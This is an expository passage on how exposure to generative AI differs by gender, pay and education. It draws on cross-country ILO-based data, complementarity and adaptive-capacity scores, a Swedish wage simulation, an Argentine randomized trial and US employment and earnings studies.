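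Differences between countries also support the explanation. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combined the ILO's 2025 scores with national employment data and compared women's and men's average exposure, which requires no cut-off. Women were more exposed in 126 of 138 countries (91%), and the median gap was 13.7% of a country's overall exposure. The ILO's 2026 brief gives a similar figure, 88% of countries, but the results are not independent because Murugan and colleagues used the ILO's scores and employment statistics.

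The gap between women's and men's exposure is larger in some countries than in others. Differences in how many women and men do white-collar work (management, professional, technical and clerical jobs) explained about half of this variation, and adding sales jobs raised the figure to 88%. In the Philippines, where many women work in services, sales, clerical and professional jobs, women's average exposure was 0.30 and men's was 0.22.

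India and Pakistan are among the exceptions. Women's average exposure was 0.20 in both countries, compared with 0.22 for men in India and 0.23 in Pakistan. A larger share of women's employment there is in farming and household businesses, where generative AI can help little. Low exposure in such countries also reflects how few women have paid work in offices, schools or public administration, so it is hardly a sign of advantage. Women's average exposure would rise as more of them moved from farms into office and sales jobs.

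National income affects the gap through this mix of jobs, which helps explain why the ILO's Gradient 4 ratio is higher in rich countries than worldwide. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which covers automation technologies more broadly, found that women's exposure to substitution was on average 1.77 percentage points higher than men's. It also attributed most of the gap to women and men working in different occupations. But when exposure is compared by industry instead of occupation, men are more exposed in high-income economies. An industry average combines a factory's payroll clerk with its machine operators, so it can miss women's concentration in clerical jobs, which drives the result by occupation.

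For the country figures, Murugan and colleagues had employment data for only 40 broad occupational groups, one of which combines lawyers with musicians. They also assumed that an occupation is equally exposed in every country, so a secretary with a paper filing system in one country has the same score as one who works entirely on a computer in another.

### How the wage and gender findings fit together

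A group can have lower average pay and higher average exposure than another, even if exposure rises with pay across the whole workforce. Suppose an economy has equal numbers of builders, engineers, clerks and nurses, where all the builders and engineers are men and all the clerks and nurses are women.

| Occupation | Sex | Exposure | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Men | 0.1 | $22 |
| Engineers | Men | 0.5 | $46 |
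| Clerks | Women | 0.5 | $24 |
| Nurses | Women | 0.3 | $32 |

Women have an average exposure of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for men, though women earn an average of $28 and men $34. The two more exposed occupations still pay more on average ($35) than the two less exposed ones ($27). Exposure rises steeply with pay among men but falls with pay among women.

The numbers in this example are invented, but Pew's pay figures show a similar, weaker pattern. Men in high-exposure jobs earn $8 an hour more than men in medium-exposure jobs, while women in high-exposure jobs earn $1 an hour less than women in medium-exposure jobs. The clerical jobs that raise women's exposure are office jobs that pay less than professional work. They may also help explain why Mouchel and colleagues found nearly as many highly exposed workers in the second-lowest fifth of occupations by pay as in the highest.

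Murugan and colleagues compared the ILO's scores with those of Eloundou and colleagues across broad occupational groups and found a correlation of 0.95. The findings that exposure rises with pay in the United States and that women are more exposed than men in most countries can therefore both come from largely the same ranking of occupations.

The gender gap is more sensitive to the choice of measure than the education pattern. The OECD measured the overlap between AI's capabilities and the abilities each job needs, much as Felten and colleagues did, and found women and men about equally exposed across 22 countries. On that measure, the most exposed occupations include chief executives, IT professionals, and science and engineering professionals, and women hold fewer than 35% of the jobs in each. Clerical occupations also score high, but not at the very top. By contrast, in *A Gender Lens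 on Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues (2025) found that a higher share of women than men work in exposed occupations in most of the six economies they studied.

A measure that ranks engineers as most exposed therefore shows a stronger link with pay and a smaller gender gap than one that ranks clerks as most exposed. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of salaried graduates in India, found a similar divide in earnings. A one-standard-deviation rise in ability-based exposure was associated with about 22% higher monthly pay, but occupations exposed because their tasks are routine were not well paid.

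Pew's figures are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. Pew divides US jobs into only three levels of exposure and does not separate women in female-dominated occupations from women in male-dominated ones. The $28 average includes both female software developers and female payroll clerks, so pay could still rise with exposure among women in technical jobs even though it does not among women as a whole.

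## Evidence on whether exposure helps or harms these groups

A financial analyst and a payroll clerk can have the same exposure score but very different prospects. One view is that exposed graduates will gain, because AI will speed up parts of their work while they keep the judgement and responsibility. Another is that AI can replace much of what clerical workers do, and that these workers, mostly women without degrees, have less to fall back on if they lose their jobs. Both views could be right because they concern different people. Researchers first examined these views with calculations based on job descriptions and pre-ChatGPT wages, and later with experiments, surveys and employment records.

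### Jobs that AI might assist

Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), proposed a score for complementarity: how likely an occupation is to use AI as an aid to its workers rather than as a substitute for them. They chose 11 working conditions from O*NET that they thought would discourage employers from leaving AI unsupervised, or would require costly machinery as well as software. These make up five components:

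- communication (face-to-face contact and public speaking)
- responsibility (for outcomes and for other people's health)
- physical conditions (outdoor work and closeness to others)
- criticality (the consequences of errors, and the freedom and frequency of decisions)
- routine (how automated and structured the work already is, with routine work scoring lower)

The sixth component is the occupation's Job Zone, on the reasoning that jobs with long training can more easily add AI skills to it. The complementarity score, θ, is the average of the six on a scale from 0 to 1. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral surgeons. The team then used it to scale down Felten and colleagues' general AI exposure score:

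adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Adjusting for complementarity leaves a hand cutter's exposure unchanged but reduces an oral surgeon's to 53% of its original value. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure before the adjustment, but telemarketers have much lower complementarity. Clerical workers have the highest adjusted exposure of any broad occupational group.

In the United States, 68% of women and 51% of men worked in occupations with above-median exposure to AI. Women hold more of the professional jobs that AI might assist, but also more of the clerical jobs that it might replace.

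Graduates are also more exposed to both the potential benefits and the risks of AI, though the balance is more favourable for them. In the UK, more than 50% of graduates worked in jobs with high exposure and high complementarity, which AI might assist, compared with 17% of people with the least schooling. Another 36% of graduates were in riskier jobs, with high exposure and low complementarity, compared with 26% of the least educated. Across the six countries studied, these riskier jobs were spread fairly evenly over the earnings distribution, while the jobs AI might assist were concentrated at the top.

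*Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility* (Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2024) found that as their careers progress, graduates in Brazil and the UK often move from exposed jobs with low complementarity, which are riskier, to exposed jobs with high complementarity. If AI replaced workers in the low-complementarity jobs, later graduates could lose a common route into the high-complementarity ones.

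The complementarity score mostly measures reasons for keeping a person in charge, not whether AI makes that person more productive or better paid. Pizzinelli and colleagues used their own judgement to choose the working conditions it uses. They also thought AI might replace people even in jobs with a lot of responsibility as it became more accurate and people trusted it more.

### Sweden's gender wage gap under different assumptions

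Gardberg and colleagues combined the complementarity score with Felten and colleagues' language-model score and Swedish wage records from 2021. On a scale from 0 to 1, average exposure was 0.548 for women and 0.448 for men, a gap of 0.10. The gap falls to just under 0.07 after controlling for education, and to 0.037 after also controlling for experience, region, industry, employer and other characteristics. So women tend to hold more exposed jobs than men even when they have similar education and work at the same firm.

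The team then simulated how AI could change the gender wage gap, which was 8.7% in 2021. They assumed that pay would fall in occupations below a chosen complementarity cut-off and rise in those above it. In an occupation with an exposure of 1, pay would change by 3% a year for five years, or 15.9% in total. The change would be proportionally smaller in less exposed occupations.

| Where AI lowers pay | Change in the gender wage gap |
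|---|---|
| Nowhere | Narrows by about 17% |
| The tenth with the lowest complementarity | Narrows by about 2% |
| The half with the lowest complementarity | Widens by about 7% |
| Everywhere | Widens by about 20% |

Average exposure alone almost reproduces the first and last results. If pay rises everywhere, women gain about 8.7% (0.548 × 15.9%) and men about 7.1%. The 1.6-point difference is nearly a fifth of the original gap. The second row is more informative because losses in only a tenth of the distribution nearly cancel the benefit to women. Much of this is probably because women are concentrated in clerical work, which has low complementarity with AI.

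Gardberg and colleagues describe these results as mechanical calculations rather than predictions. They assumed the size and direction of the pay changes, and nobody in the simulation changes occupation. When they also assumed that workers in the lower half of the complementarity distribution would work fewer hours, the gap in earned income widened by about 9%.

### Who could cope with losing a job

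Even if AI displaced equal numbers of analysts and clerks, the clerks would probably find it harder to recover. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 US occupations for adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could cope if they lost their jobs. They used four measures:

- typical savings and other liquid wealth, minus unsecured debt
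- how similar the job's skills are to those of other occupations, especially growing ones
- how dense the job markets are where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The adaptive capacity index ranks occupations by the equally weighted average of four measures, each put on a common scale. Financial analysts and payroll clerks both have an exposure of 50% on Eloundou and colleagues' β, but analysts rank at the 99th percentile for adaptive capacity and payroll clerks at the 15th.

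*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that workers in more exposed occupations generally have more capacity to adapt to losing their jobs, mainly because they have more savings. The correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity is 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, but 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. Women make up 86% of this last group, and about 5 million of its workers are office clerks, secretaries and administrative assistants, or medical secretaries.

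This strongly supports the claim that exposed clerical workers have less to fall back on, but it does not show how likely they are to lose their jobs. The scores are also averages, so they miss differences such as those between a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco and a 56-year-old one who has spent their career at one small company. Most of the underlying research followed workers who lost jobs while related occupations stayed stable. If AI reduced demand for many kinds of office work at once, a secretary's skills might transfer mainly to other jobs that were also shrinking.

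The evidence is mixed on whether better-educated workers recover more easily after losing their jobs. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20% of their wages and high-school dropouts lost 3%, and another in which better-educated workers lost less.

### A trial of AI assistance by education

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Argentina that tested whether AI helps people with more education most when everyone does the same work. The participants were 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. The lower-education group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course, while the higher-education group had completed more than half.

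Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to study a report containing text, a figure and a table, then write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of participants an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Another OpenAI model graded the replies, and two economics students who independently marked a tenth of the replies gave similar scores.

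Without AI, the higher-education group scored 0.548 standard deviations above the lower-education group. Access to AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the lower-education group and 0.834 in the higher-education group, which cut the gap to 0.139. Chat records suggest that part of the remaining gap arose because the higher-education group used the assistant more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts.

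Everyone then took a short follow-up test without AI, in which they explained the root cause of the problem and answered two multiple-choice questions about the material. Lower-education participants who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, so using it had not stopped them from learning. But among participants who had been given AI, the lower-education group still scored 0.200 standard deviations below the higher-education group. The two tests differ, so the 0.200 and 0.139 gaps are not directly comparable. The follow-up came immediately after the task and covered the same material, so it cannot show whether the gains last.

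About 13% of the comparison group may have used AI against the rules, which would make the measured benefits too small. A more serious limitation is that everyone in the trial did the same task, whereas graduates and non-graduates usually do different work. The trial shows that AI can make less-educated people better at an office task. It doesn't show that employers would then hire more of them or pay them more, because that also depends on demand.

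Other research also finds that AI often helps weaker performers most. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of customer-support agents in which AI raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% to 34% among novices and less-skilled agents. But they also cite a trial among Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped the stronger performers and hurt the weaker ones.

### Who uses AI at work

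Workers can benefit from AI assistance only if they use it, and in Europe women in exposed jobs have used it less than men. Henseke (2026) analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in *From Exposure to Adoption*. In the survey, 12% used generative AI for their job, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. Use rose with occupational exposure, more steeply among workers with higher education. The gender gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations, where AI has the most potential to help.

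Henseke cites two national studies of the gender gap in AI use, which was six percentage points in the UK and 16 points across 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. The Danish gap persisted among colleagues doing similar tasks in the same workplace. Danish women more often said they needed training or were unsure that AI would be useful, while men who didn't use it more often cited their employer's restrictions. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, add that care responsibilities leave women less time to learn new tools, and that others may judge women who use AI as less competent.

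These gaps may already have changed, because most of the European interviews took place in the first half of 2024. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) finds that similar shares of men and women in the United States now use chatbots, though men use them more often. Even equal use would not protect everyone, because a receptionist can lose work to an automated phone system whether or not they use a chatbot.

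### Changes in US employment

Pew's latest analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), offers the most direct comparison of what has happened to these groups. Pew scored 480 occupations for exposure to generative AI and compared US employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. On a scale from 0 to 3.5, construction labourers score 0.70, bank tellers 1.64 and financial managers 3.20 (*Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds*, 2026).

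Adkins (2026) reports in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that employment in the most exposed occupations grew overall. Each extra point of exposure was associated with a 6.3% increase in men's employment and a 0.2% increase in women's. Adkins also reports the results by education.

| Education | Men, per point of exposure | Women, per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
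| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

The declines among women without degrees are consistent with AI replacing clerical workers, but Pew's analysis cannot show that AI caused them. It excludes 2020–22, but not the lasting effects of the pandemic. A receptionist job cut in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and never restored would still count as part of the decline. The exposure scores also measure what AI could do, not how much employers use it.

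The men's figures need particular care because few men without degrees work in highly exposed jobs. Many instead drive trucks, build houses or move freight. A small number of hires in exposed jobs can therefore produce a large percentage increase. Rising education could also affect the women's figures. If graduates replaced retiring secretaries who had no degree, employment would fall among less-educated women even if the number of secretaries stayed the same.

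The flat result for graduates may hide differences by age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied US payroll records up to September 2025. They found that, after accounting for firm-wide changes, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks instead of augmenting workers. This age pattern challenges the view that exposed professionals will generally gain, because graduates need a first job to get the experience that seems to protect workers.

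### Pay and the value of education

Wages also differ between occupations where AI use leans toward augmentation and those where it leans toward automation. In a study published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth in October 2025, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns matched Claude conversations to occupations and US wage data. Average pay was $55 an hour in the ten occupations where augmenting use most exceeded automating use, and $33 in the ten where automating use most exceeded augmenting use. The average across all occupations was $37.62.

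With controls for workers' characteristics and job content, 1% more augmenting exposure was associated with an estimated 2.5% higher wages, and 1% more automating exposure with an estimated 2.3% lower wages. Occupations with a lot of one kind of use tend to have a lot of the other, which makes it hard to estimate their separate effects reliably. The direction of causation is also unclear. Software developers were well paid long before chatbots were available, and people in well-paid jobs may have more work that suits collaboration with AI.

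Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, come closer to isolating a change since ChatGPT. They used US earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to estimate how much more workers earn for each additional year of schooling than others in the same occupation. They compared this premium in the most and least exposed quarters of occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

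Before ChatGPT, each year of schooling added about 7.5 log points to pay in the exposed occupations (for small changes, a log point is roughly 1%). This return then fell by 0.55 log points relative to less exposed occupations. For four extra years of schooling, that would reduce the pay advantage from about 35% to 32%. The same comparison around the start of the pandemic showed no similar change, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation.

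The paper argues that AI makes knowledge that people can write down and teach more widely available, so employers pay less extra for it. The Argentine trial found a similar narrowing in performance. Practical experience became more valuable early in a career. The return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers with three years' experience but fell by 0.12 log points for those with 25 years, perhaps because some of what the more experienced workers knew applied to older ways of working.

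The study measures pay differences between more and less educated workers in exposed occupations. These can shrink while both groups' wages rise or while both fall, so a smaller return to schooling does not mean that graduates' pay fell.
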